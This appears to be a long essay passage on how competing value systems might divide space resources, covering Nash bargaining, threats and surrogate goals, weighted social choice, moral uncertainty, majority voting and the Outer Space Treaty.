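A side's bargaining power in this model includes the power it could gain later. Tomasik compares a growing movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Groupon refused Google's offer of $5.75 billion, and by 2012 its stock market value was lower than that. He thinks concern for wild animals may grow a great deal, so he would not settle early for small concessions. By the same logic, a patient value system with 1 percent of all wealth should hold out for more than 1 percent if it expects its share to grow.

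A side can also have something to offer that its power doesn't reflect. In another of his examples, one party wants only paperclips and has twice the power of another that wants only staples, so they would split all resources two to one. But suppose staples can be made with paperclips inside, so that a staple galaxy yields half as many paperclips as a paperclip galaxy. The staple makers would want something in return for doing this. Under Nash's rule, they get half of all resources instead of a third, and the paperclip makers end up with 75 percent of the paperclips they could have made if they had used all the resources, up from 67 percent.

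Some parties would refuse any compromise of this kind. If someone thinks a mind twice as large is four times as valuable, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it. They would therefore prefer an even chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such views are rare. People with sacred values are a more familiar problem, since offers of money can make them less willing to compromise. They seem more willing to trade one sacred value for another.

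Distance would also make bargaining slow. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across that includes our own. Sending representatives and getting their decisions back would take up to 110 million years. He estimates 10,000 rounds of talks in a trillion years, ignoring the expansion of space. If galaxies outside the Local Group drift out of reach within 150 billion years, as Ord calculates, there is time for fewer than 1,400 rounds. Bargaining would therefore be easiest before the first probes leave.

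### More than two parties

With three or more parties, the split can depend on how many of them hold the same values. Treutlein considers three parties dividing one unit of gain. Two of them have identical values, so whatever one gets also satisfies the other. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the pair half, which Treutlein thinks is wrong because the pair is two parties. Nash's rule gives the pair two thirds.

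Nash's rule therefore favors value systems represented by more parties, so a faction would gain by splitting itself into many nominal parties. D and E would have good reason to fight over who counts as a party. N would be less at risk, because with equal fallbacks D would need more than 100 parties for each of N's before it got any near resources.

Some parties can also do better by leaving others out of a deal. In another of Treutlein's examples, Nash's rule gives three parties 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The third party gets the most even though it can do little for the other two. Those two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have no reason to accept the joint deal.

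Sometimes no agreement can satisfy everyone. Suppose three parties acting separately score 5, 5 and 15, because the third benefits from what the other two happen to do. If the first two instead agree to pursue a goal they share, they score 8 each and the third falls to 5. The third will not accept less than 15, the pair will not accept less than 8 each, and no available outcome provides both. A bargain between two value systems can therefore leave a third much worse off than if all three had acted separately.

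### Threats

Nash's 1950 paper assumed that neither side could affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) dropped this assumption and let each side choose what it would do if talks failed, knowing that this choice would affect the terms of the agreement.

Suppose Alice and Bob hold 50 units each of something both value. Alice can spend 5 units to make Bob lose 30. If she is committed to doing this unless he agrees to her terms, her fallback drops to 45 and his to 20. An agreement would save the other 35 units, and each gets half of those:

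Alice: 45 + 17.5 = 62.5

Bob: 20 + 17.5 = 37.5

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 50 | 50 |
| Alice threatens and Bob settles | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses and she carries it out | 45 | 20 |

Alice gains 12.5 units without carrying out her threat. Her gain is half the difference between what Bob would lose and what she would lose if she carried it out, so in this model she benefits from any threat that would hurt Bob more than it would hurt her. Bob's best reply is a threat of his own. If he can give up 10 units to make her lose 20, the fallbacks become 25 for Alice and 10 for Bob, and she settles for 57.5. But a breakdown in talks would now destroy 65 of the 100 units.

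Bob ends up worse off than if he and Alice had never negotiated. Treutlein gives a similar example in which a player scores 3 if everyone does what is best for themselves, but only 2.5 in the agreement that follows from threats. A bargain that improves on both sides' fallbacks can therefore still be bad for one side if the other side chose the fallbacks.

The same threat would gain D nothing against N. If both start with fallbacks of 50.5 and D spends 5 points to make N lose 30, N's possible gain from full specialisation rises to 79.5 and D's to 54.5. N's gain is still far less than 100 times D's, so they specialise as they would have without the threat. To get any near resources, D would have to push N's fallback below minus 5,350 points, although the difference to N between getting nothing and getting everything is only 101 points. That would be possible only if N cared very strongly about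 something D could do, such as filling galaxies with suffering.

### Refusing to pay

Nash's model makes the strong assumption that the parties are bound to carry out their threats if bargaining fails. If Bob refuses, Alice must spend 5 units to harm him and gets nothing in return. Unless something binds her, she would do better not to carry out the threat, and Bob may guess this. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) extends the theory to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. Enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting than in Nash's one-off negotiation.

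Bob can also commit himself in advance. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. If Bob visibly commits to refusing anything below 50 before Alice makes a threat, she can only lose 5 by threatening him, so she doesn't.

The outcome then depends on who commits first and whether the other side notices. If Alice has already committed, Bob does best to pay. If both commit without knowing that the other has, she carries out the threat and they are left with 45 and 20.

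Bob can deter Alice's threat without being certain to refuse. Alice gains 12.5 units if he gives in and loses 5 if he refuses, so she expects to gain from a threat only if the chance of refusal is below about 71 percent. If she threatens many people and a third refuse, she still gains an average of 6.7 units per threat, and each person who refuses loses 30.

Treutlein argues that rational agents should not give in to coercion, so the outcome that follows a threat should not count as the fallback. But extortion and fair trade can't be told apart without deciding what would have happened by default. If D asks N for payment in return for not building something N finds hideous, N has to know whether D wanted to build it anyway, which is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust again. Treutlein points to recent work on bargaining rules that resist threats as a possible way forward, but does not settle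 how to choose the default.

### When threats are carried out

A failed threat can do far more harm than a successful one, which takes some of the victim's resources, such as a few galaxies. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he thinks worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

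Threats mainly harm moral views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones. Suppose someone thinks that a galaxy full of suffering is 100 times as bad as a flourishing one is good. If threateners carry out their threats in 1 percent of galaxies and the other 99 percent flourish, the total value per 100 galaxies is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe.

Forethought describes two other kinds of view that are similarly vulnerable to threats. The first counts good and bad separately, with a ceiling on the value of good things but none on the badness of bad things. In a universe this large, even rare atrocities could then outweigh everything good. The second weighs good and bad equally, but people who hold it may discover that suffering takes far fewer resources to produce. Views that set a ceiling on the total and don't weigh bad things heavily are much less vulnerable,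 since the future would still be nearly as good as it could be if a few threats were carried out.

People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Strategy-stealing likewise fails when the majority won't copy a ruthless minority's tactics.

Forethought isn't sure that all parties would agree to a legal ban on threats, which seems the obvious solution, or that a ban would last. Those who benefit from threats would demand something for giving them up. Forethought also says it hasn't studied the subject closely and that little has been published on it, partly because people worry that spreading the ideas could make threats more common. Still, its conclusion that preventing such threats deserves serious effort, even if it requires some sacrifice, seems right because so many different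 moral views stand to lose from them.

### Making threats less harmful

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), Tobias Baumann of the Center on Long-Term Risk suggested redirecting threats by giving an AI an extra goal that its owner doesn't really care about, such as preventing the existence of some pointless object. If the AI treats the object as being as bad as the harm its owner does care about, a threatener can just as well threaten to build the object. If the AI then refuses to give in and the threatener follows through, the result is a useless object and no suffering.

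Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalize a broader version of the idea mathematically in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). They consider people who leave their negotiations to representatives, such as AI systems. These people can agree in advance to change their representatives' instructions so that every possible result is at least as good for all of them as the result they would otherwise have got. They don't have to predict how the negotiations will go.

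Alice and Bob could instruct their representatives to treat destroying a token as if it destroyed 30 of Bob's units. The representatives would then bargain exactly as before, so any settlement would still give Alice 62.5 and Bob 37.5. If talks failed, Alice would still end with 45, but Bob would keep his 50 instead of falling to 20. Alice would be no worse off, so she has no reason to object.

The arrangement makes failed threats harmless, but Alice still gains as much as before from successful ones, so it protects Bob's animals but not his share of resources. It also requires Bob's representative to be exactly as willing to make concessions to protect the token as to protect the animals. If it is less willing, Alice will go back to threatening the animals, and if it is more willing, Bob invites extra threats. Alice must also believe that Bob won't cancel the token goal as soon as she threatens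 it, which is easier to show for an AI whose workings others can inspect than for a person.

### Whether threat advantage can be just

In his 1954 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite asked whether the mathematics used to work out what bargainers would accept could also be used to work out what was fair. He published the lecture in 1955 as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*.

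Braithwaite's example is about two musicians who live in neighbouring flats with thin walls. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet, and both can practise only at the same hour of the evening. Each would most like to play while the other is silent. But Matthew would rather both played than neither, while Luke prefers silence to the noise, so Matthew has less to lose if they don't agree. Braithwaite's method resembled Nash's but compared the two men's scores in its own way. It gave Matthew 26 evenings out of every 43 and Luke 17.

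John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that Matthew gets the extra evenings only because he can tolerate the noise. If Matthew played the drums and didn't care whether Luke practised the violin, the same analysis would let him play whenever he liked. Rawls held that a person's capacity to intimidate others has no bearing on what they are justly owed, and that Braithwaite's analysis lacked a morally acceptable starting point. He would have people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be, so that nobody has an advantage to use.

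Rawls denied that Braithwaite's division was fair. One could reply that Braithwaite took the two men's preferences as given and advised them on how to cooperate, which is a more modest task than designing a just society. Luke does get 17 evenings of peace. But this reply defends the division as prudent and doesn't show that it is fair.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier proposed that rational people would bargain by making the largest relative concession as small as possible, which for two parties gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky result. Before they bargain, however, they must set aside whatever anyone has gained by making others worse off, a condition he adapted from John Locke's theory of property. The condition would put Alice and Bob back at 50 each.

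Gauthier was arguing partly against the economist James Buchanan. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan let people bargain from whatever they could hold by work, theft and defence, since anyone who could do better by fighting would reject other terms. Gauthier answered with a story about masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would be better off without the whips and chains. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep serving. Gauthier argued that people have no reason to keep an agreement that rests on coercion after the coercion ends.

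Critics replied that this gives the masters a good reason to keep their power to coerce. Brian Barry argued in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that people who cooperate only for their own advantage have no reason to ignore bargaining power, and that a fair starting point has to come from a separate commitment to impartiality. Barry's argument seems better where the stronger side can keep its power, because Gauthier's story shows why a division made under threat may not outlast the threat but gives the stronger side no reason to stop threatening.

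How much a party would lose by returning to an even start depends on whom it is bargaining with. Suppose D got its fallback of 90 percent by force, and that without force D and N would each have had half. Under Gauthier's rule, returning to the even start raises N from 92.7 points to 100 and lowers D by only 0.07 points. If D could expect 74 percent of the distant resources in a settlement with E, an even start would reduce its share by 24 percentage points, and D would have a strong reason to refuse.

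## Weights in a shared decision rule

Parties bargain when none of them can settle the matter alone. If a single government, autocrat, AI or foundation controls the resources, it can use a rule to divide them. Under most such rules, it scores every possible division by the standards of each value system, multiplies each score by a weight, and picks the division with the highest total.

Whether a value system with 80 percent of the weight gets 80 percent of the resources depends mainly on how the scores rise with resources.

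### The same weights, different divisions

Suppose two value systems want the same resource, and the authority gives them weights of w and 1 − w. It picks the first one's share, x, to maximise

w × u(x) + (1 − w) × u(1 − x)

If u is linear, an extra unit is always worth w on one side and 1 − w on the other, so everything goes to the side with the larger weight. If extra units lose value as a share grows, the authority stops where the next unit would add equally much on either side. With θ again measuring how quickly wants saturate, the shares satisfy

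x / (1 − x) = (w / (1 − w))^(1/θ)

| How value rises with resources | Weights 51/49 | Weights 80/20 | Weights 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (θ = 0) | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| Square root (θ = 0.5) | 52/48 | 94/6 | 99.99/0.01 |
| Logarithm (θ = 1) | 51/49 | 80/20 | 99/1 |
| Faster saturation (θ = 2) | 50.5/49.5 | 67/33 | 91/9 |

With linear values, the authority's division of resources depends only on which value system has the larger weight. Raising that weight from 51 to 99 percent changes nothing, but lowering it from 51 to 49 percent reverses the division. Rivals such as D and E would therefore fight hardest over the few percentage points around 50.

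The authority can still share a resource between linear value systems if it adds up the logarithms of their scores. Weights of 80/20 then give shares of 80/20. Adding logarithms in this way is the same as Nash's weighted rule when both sides would get nothing without a deal.

For N and D, the authority maximises w × U_D + (1 − w) × U_N, where w is now D's weight. Moving all the near resources from N to D adds w to the total and subtracts 100(1 − w), so the authority does it only if w is above 100/101. Likewise, it gives N the distant resources only if w is below 1/101. Any weight on D between about 1 and 99 percent therefore leads to full specialisation.

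These limits are the same as in the competitive market, but the outcomes beyond them differ. In the market, N could still sell its small holding and finish with 10.1 points if D owned 99.9 percent of everything, whereas under the shared rule N gets nothing if D has 99.9 percent of the weight.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up scores comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a weighted sum from conditions that look very modest. In the usual modern version there are three:

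- Each person follows expected utility theory, so a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The authority does too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the authority.

It follows that the authority must rank options by some weighted sum of people's scores.

For example, suppose the authority can either give D and E half of the distant resources each, or toss a coin and give everything to the winner. Both have linear values, so each is indifferent between a guaranteed half and an even chance of the whole. The third condition then requires the authority to be indifferent too, so it rules out preferring the equal split out of a dislike of unequal outcomes.

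The essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this to an AI that acts for all of humanity. It argues that a designer who wants to add a term for equality should drop the term rather than the theorem's conditions, because intuitions about sharing goods are a poor guide to sharing utility. This is persuasive for goods like money, since the scores already reflect that a second million is worth less than the first. It is harder to accept when most of the universe is being divided and one side gets none of it.

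The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second condition in 1967. If the authority weighs D and E equally, the sum is the same whether it hands everything to D or tosses a coin. Many people think the coin is fairer, because it gives E a chance. An authority that prefers the coin for this reason violates expected utility theory, but is not obviously making a mistake.

The three conditions don't determine the size of the weights. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, repeats a long-standing criticism that the weights can't be separated from the scores. If the authority multiplies all of D's scores by ten and divides D's weight by ten, every decision stays the same. A weight of 80 percent therefore means nothing until somebody sets the scales for the scores. Mononen shows that one can often identify the weights if people's preferences depart from expected utility theory,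 but that requires dropping one of the theorem's assumptions.

Harsanyi had other arguments. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* counts three, including one about an impartial observer who imagines having an equal chance of being anyone. The equal chance gives every person the same weight, so a value system's weight grows with the number of people who hold it. But the observer still has to compare being someone with one set of values to being someone with another, which is the problem of scale again.

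### Putting scores on one scale

The choice of scale can matter far more than the weights. Suppose one value system scores 1 point per galaxy, and another scores the natural logarithm of the number of galaxies it has. If the authority gives their scores equal weight, the second system gets exactly one of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Another galaxy would add only 0.69 points to its score, but would add 1 point to the first system's score.

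A common remedy is to rescale each value system's scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for everyone. With the weights still equal, if one galaxy counts as 0 and all the galaxies count as 1 on both scales, the second value system gets about 840 million galaxies.

Scaling by range has a flaw, though. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter morally and has four applications to consider.

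| Proposal | Score if all sentient animals count | Score if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease that also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiment, both columns have a range of 10, and the disease project wins if the grant-maker weighs the two views equally. The rat experiment has no chance of being funded, but including it increases the range of the first column to 70. The disease project's 5-point advantage over cash then falls from half of the first view's range to a fourteenth. On the other view, cash is better by a tenth of the range, so cash wins. Adding an option that is terrible for animals has changed the result to the one preferred by the view on which animals don't count.

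Some philosophers prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. In this example, that produces the same switch to cash. Equalising the variance also helps views that score very few options highly. Suppose there are 100 options. One view gives a single option a score of 1 and the rest 0. Another gives 1 to half of the options and 0 to the other half, which includes the first view's top option. The first view's scores hardly vary, so equalising the variance magnifies them, and its top option wins with only 17 percent of the weight.

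Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over serious options, leaving out any option that is worse than another on one view and no better on the rest. This solves the problem with the rats, but anyone who can choose which serious options to list still has some control over the weights.

### Weights that copy the market

One way to choose weights is to use those that would reproduce a market's outcome. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive market produces the same allocation as an authority maximising a particular weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of how much utility an extra dollar would give them. An extra dollar usually adds less utility for the rich, so they get larger weights.

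For N and D, the Negishi weights equal the starting shares. If D owns 90 percent of everything, all the distant resources together cost 9 times as much as all the near ones. The sum that buys all the near resources gives N 100 points, but it buys D only a ninth of the distant ones, or 11.1 points. The weights are proportional to the inverses of these numbers, which are in the ratio 1 to 9, so N's weight is 10 percent and D's is 90 percent.

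Economists disagree about whether to use Negishi weights in climate models that add up the welfare of rich and poor regions. If everyone has equal weight, the best policy in such a model includes enormous transfers from rich to poor, because a dollar is worth more to a poor person. Negishi weights, which William Nordhaus and Zili Yang used in their 1996 RICE model, prevent this by giving richer people more weight. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a person with ten times the income gets ten times the weight, so a dollar of damage counts the same for both people.

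Elizabeth Stanton, another economist, objected in 2011 that this treats the present distribution of income as right and hides a moral judgement in a technical step. Defenders reply that the models are meant to find efficient cuts in emissions, and that governments aren't going to make the transfers anyway. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast, or of a policy that has to leave incomes alone. It is much weaker for an authority deciding who gets galaxies nobody owns yet, since there is no existing distribution to preserve.

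### Whose volition counts

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. One of Nardo's five routes is based on this proposal.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only on strong agreement among many people, not on a weighted sum of their wishes. He also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to bring it about. N and D would probably do well under this rule, because neither much minds what the other wants to do. D and E would disagree about the distant galaxies however long they thought, so the AI would need another rule for those.

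Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate the wishes of all humans alive at the time, which leaves out animals, future people and AI systems. He argued that if people would want to include others after learning and thinking more, the AI would find that out and include them. Critics can answer that those left out then depend entirely on the goodwill of those who were counted. Cows' interests, for example, would count only as much as humans would want them to after reflection.

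Counting heads at a particular date would also make the weights depend on how many supporters each value system happened to have then. Suppose the AI did add up scores, after putting them on scales of equal range and weighting each value system by its number of supporters. The exact count would hardly matter for N. If D's supporters valued every galaxy equally, about two dozen supporters of N among 8 billion people would be enough to secure the Local Group for N. But a single extra supporter of D or E could decide which of them got everything else.

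### A budget divided by credence

The most detailed work on dividing by weight is about a much smaller decision-maker, one person with a budget who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory's weight is the person's credence in it, or how likely they think it is to be right.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) starts with a case called Torn Up, in which Jane is about to give away her fortune. According to one moral theory, she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and according to another, she should support local soup kitchens. Many people feel that she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has divided its spending among what it calls worldviews in a roughly similar way. But the standard theories of moral uncertainty hardly ever recommend a proportional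 split.

Under the simplest of them, My Favourite Theory, people act on whichever theory they find most likely. If Jane has 60 percent credence in the theory that favours deworming, she gives everything to deworming. The result can depend on how finely one divides the theories. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines someone with 1 percent credence in each of 98 theories that all rank option A best and B worst, and 2 percent in one theory that ranks them the other way round. Under My Favourite Theory, this person chooses B. Under a variant called My Favourite Option, which adds up the credences behind each option, they choose A.

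Most philosophers who write on the subject prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for an option are according to a theory, and its expected value is the average across theories, weighted by credence. Suppose Jane has 60 percent credence in a theory that favours deworming and 40 percent in one that favours soup kitchens. Under each theory, each percent of her money is worth 5 units at the favoured charity and 1 at the other. If she gives d percent to deworming, the average is 260 + 0.8d. This rises with d, so she maximises it by giving everything to deworming and nothing to the soup kitchens. This is the linear row of the first table in this section, with credences as the weights.

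The argument for averaging is much stronger in what philosophers call Jackson cases, after Frank Jackson. These have a safe option that nobody thinks is the very best. Lloyd gives this example:

| Option | Theory 1 (51% credence) | Theory 2 (49% credence) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both give A, even though there is a 49 percent chance that A is terrible. Averaging gives B, which seems clearly right.

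Averaging also lets a theory with very low credence determine the decision if the stakes are high enough under that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But about 10^19 insects are alive at any time, over a billion times the number of humans, so she spends nearly all her time and money on them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this fanaticism and are not certain that it is a mistake. The question matters for dividing the universe because an authority with one-in-a-million credence in a view that counts every galaxy equally could give that view almost everything, since its scores run into the billions.

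### Parliaments and markets inside one head

In 2009, Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach, a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Under ordinary majority voting, delegates with 51 percent of the seats would have no reason to negotiate. Bostrom's solution was to have the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning is proportional to its votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. The majority would then make concessions because it would believe it could lose.

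This voting model relies on a useful deception and doesn't specify what deals the delegates would make. Two more precise versions drop the voting. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, imaginary representatives of the theories bargain under Nash's rule, each weighted by the credence in its theory. In Lloyd's model, each representative owns a share of the budget proportional to that credence and can spend or trade it.

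The difference matters when theories treat risk differently, because Nash's rule gives less to a more cautious party. Suppose that if talks fail, the representatives draw lots for the whole budget, and global health has a 60 percent chance of winning it and future generations 40 percent. In the cautious case below, the theory that favours global health values an amount of money at its square root.

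| Rule | Part of the budget that goes to the theory with 60% credence |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory or My Favourite Option | 100% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, favourites five times as good | 100% |
| Nash bargaining, both theories linear | 60% |
| Nash bargaining, larger theory cautious about risk | 50% |
| Property rights | 60% |

Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose money because it is cautious, and this seems right if the lottery exists only in the model. But his own approach assumes that credence should translate into ownership. The proportional result for Jane's fortune follows from that assumption and is not evidence for it.

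Ownership lets theories trade working time as well as money. In another of Lloyd's cases, Kathleen has to choose a career as well as a charity. One theory values research on climate change most, and the other values donations to global health. The first theory's representative can use money to buy working hours from the second's. Kathleen then spends more time on climate research, and gives more money to global health, than her credence in each theory would suggest.

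Kaczmarek and colleagues combine the two models. Their representatives own shares of the budget, as in Lloyd's model, and settle deals by Nash's rule. In one case, Jane is torn equally between a theory on which she should pay for fertility treatment, because more happy people make the world better, and one on which she should pay for contraception, because it is wrong to create people. If she splits the money, the two gifts cancel out, as in Ord's gun control example. On each theory, malaria nets are worth 3, compared with 10 for the gift it recommends and −10 for the gift the other recommends. The representatives therefore agree to spend everything on nets, and each gains 3 points compared with splitting the money.

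Unequal credences make the compromise less complete. If Jane has 80 percent credence in the first theory and 20 percent in the second, the same formula puts about 56 percent of the money into fertility treatment and 44 percent into nets. Contraception gets nothing, but the second theory's representative still prefers this to an 80/20 split between fertility treatment and contraception.

Many choices don't involve anything divisible. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding the matter equal to the person's credence in the theory they represent. Their example is a flooded mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. Using all the bricks to block one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the rest, while dividing the bricks between the shafts kills them all. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries.

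On a view where all animals count equally, the lottery is worth an average of 15 and blocking neither shaft is worth 18. On a view where a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe, the lottery is worth 7.5 and blocking neither is worth 9. Both representatives therefore do better by blocking neither, and a literal proportional split would have been the worst choice available. The published table has 16 and 8 instead of 18 and 9, which doesn't change the result.

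When no deal is possible, the choice would have to be made by lottery, and the three philosophers disagree about whether that is acceptable. Suppose someone has 10 percent credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. One of the three finds it plausible to give pushing him a 10 percent chance, and another finds this wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to take whichever option has the highest chance of winning, which brings back the rule that the largest weight takes everything.

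### One big decision or many small ones

In bargaining models, the result depends on whether the authority settles several matters together or one at a time, and this could leave N and D much worse off. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with two choices, where each theory cares much more about a different one. If the theories' representatives bargain over each choice separately, a coin toss decides each one. If they bargain over both together, each representative gives way on the choice its theory cares less about.

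The same thing would happen in space. If an authority used Nash's rule with equal weights to divide the near resources and later the distant ones, N and D would each get half of both and score 50.5. If it applied the rule once to all the resources together, they would each score 100. A weighted sum gives full specialisation either way, because it compares how much each side would gain from each resource.

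Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that one should bargain over all the plans one can decide on now. For Jane, that could include her career and her donations. For a government, it would presumably mean bargaining over the Moon and Mars together, rather than the Moon this year and Mars the next as if they were unrelated. But nobody can plan for every contingency, so some separate decisions are unavoidable.

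Another oddity of Nash's rule is that, with linear values, it treats splitting a budget in half as exactly as good as tossing a coin for all of it, like the earlier toss between D and E. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who feel drawn to splitting would be just as happy with the coin. They also note that the rule can rank the coin toss above both of its possible results. This violates expected utility theory, and therefore one of Harsanyi's conditions, so his conclusion doesn't apply to the rule.

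For these reasons, they tentatively judged bargaining worse than the best version of expected choiceworthiness. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024), the published version, treats this as an open question.

Another problem is that each imaginary representative is certain its own theory is true, so it has good reason to oppose further study that would probably lower the credence in that theory from, say, 60 to 50 percent. Real value systems with fixed weights could study freely, but better arguments would not change the division of resources.

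### When spending departs from the first allocation

Suppose a foundation splits its budget equally among global health, animal welfare and preventing global catastrophes, and lets each branch spend its share as it likes. The final spending can be quite different from an equal split, even if nobody changes their mind about what matters.

Two branches might pool their money for a project that neither likes best, much like a hybrid good. If they contribute equally and returns don't diminish, each branch has to consider the project at least half as good as its own favourite. Branches with very different aims, like these three, will seldom find such a project.

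The global health and animal welfare branches may find it easier to avoid harming each other than to find a project they both admire. People tend to eat more meat as they get richer, so work that reduces poverty can increase factory farming. The global health branch could avoid the projects with the worst side effects, and the animal welfare branch could offer something in return.

Timing creates larger shifts. The catastrophe branch may think the next decade is decisive because of AI, while poverty programs will still need money afterwards. The catastrophe branch could then borrow most of the other branches' budgets now and repay them later. An observer who saw only the first ten years would conclude that the foundation cared about little besides catastrophes. N could likewise borrow from D, spending early and repaying in the distant future.

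The branches could also bet on how quickly AI will advance. If the global health branch doubts that progress will be fast, it could give the catastrophe branch money now in return for a larger sum later if progress turns out to be slow. Even branches that agree on the odds may want such a bet, because money is worth more to the catastrophe branch if the danger is real.

Loans and bets both depend on someone paying later. By then, the borrower might have lost its funding or face an emergency that seems more important than its promise. If the borrower succeeds, the foundation might also become more confident in the borrower's cause and give it more of future budgets, leaving the lender with less. A single foundation can enforce repayment because it controls the money, but separate donors or star systems would need some other guarantee.

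### What a majority can ban

Majority voting protects N and D less well than any of the weighted rules above. Suppose N's supporters have 51 percent of the votes, and everyone votes first on the near resources and then on the distant ones. N wins both votes, but it gains only one point from the distant resources, while D loses 100. A weighted sum with 49 percent of the weight on D would have given D all the distant resources. Votes show which option people prefer but not how strongly, and a bloc with a secure majority has no need to trade votes with the minority.

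If no bloc has a majority, the result is unstable. Suppose N, D and E each have a third of the votes. N and E can agree that N takes the near resources and E the distant ones, which leaves D with nothing. D can then offer N all the near resources and a tenth of the distant ones. Under that deal, N gets 100.1 points instead of 100, D gets 90, and E gets nothing. E can then make N a better offer. Some majority can always overturn the latest deal, so the outcome depends heavily on who decides when the voting stops.

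A majority can also forbid a use of resources without taking them. Suppose N's supporters are the majority and mildly dislike what D plans to do with its galaxies, which lowers N's score by h points. They give up nothing by voting for a ban, so they will vote for one whenever h is above zero, even though D loses 100 points and the galaxies stay empty. An authority that maximized a weighted sum of the scores, with 49 percent of the weight on D and 51 percent on N, would impose the ban only if h were above 96.

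Property rights don't solve this if the majority can restrict what owners do. D might offer a small part of the near resources in exchange for permission, since that would more than make up for a mild dislike. But a new majority could bring back the ban and ask for more. Some of N's supporters might also refuse any offer because they think what D wants is wrong, not just unpleasant.

Requiring a larger majority helps only if the default is right. If the law allows every use of distant galaxies unless two thirds vote to forbid it, D's 49 percent can protect its plans. But if every use needs two-thirds approval, N's 51 percent can keep the galaxies empty forever, as could any group with just over a third of the votes. Yudkowsky wants blocking to be easier than acting, which carries the same risk, because an AI that does nothing is as bad as a ban for a value system like D.

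## Proposals for the first division of space resources

Trade, war and bargaining all begin from what each side already holds, but nobody yet owns the distant galaxies. Either someone decides how to divide them first, or they go to whoever gets there first. People will act now based on what they expect that decision to be.

To compare the proposals, suppose a world has 8 billion people and 20 billion galaxies. The 90 percent of people with saturating values together own half of all wealth, and the 10 percent with linear values own the other half. Suppose also that a thousandth of a galaxy (at least 50 million stars) satisfies a person with saturating values almost fully. Satisfying all 7.2 billion of them to that degree would take about 7 million galaxies, less than 0.05 percent of the total.

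### What the law allows now

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. In *Governing Outer Space*, Sandler (2025) calls this treaty and its companion agreements on rescue, liability and registration the backbone of space law, but argues that they are poorly suited to current commercial and military activity in space. According to The Space Review, the treaty reflects a Cold War assumption that states would run all activity there.

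The ban doesn't mention private claims, and people disagree about them. Henry Hertzfeld, director of the Space Policy Institute, said at an event covered by Broadband Breakfast that property rights can exist without sovereignty. Reason's *Why You Can't Settle Mars or Colonize the Moon* presents the treaty as an obstacle to the real property rights that settlers would need. A company's title to land is worth little unless some state protects it, and a state that does so may in effect be appropriating the land. An American law of 2015 avoids this problem by letting citizens own what they extract from an asteroid but not the asteroid itself, though a company that could take the whole asteroid apart would end up owning nearly all of its material.

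*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) describes another gap. States must supervise their companies in space, and owners keep their property there, so a state's jurisdiction can spread with its citizens' equipment even though its territory can't. Self-copying probes could spread that jurisdiction very far.

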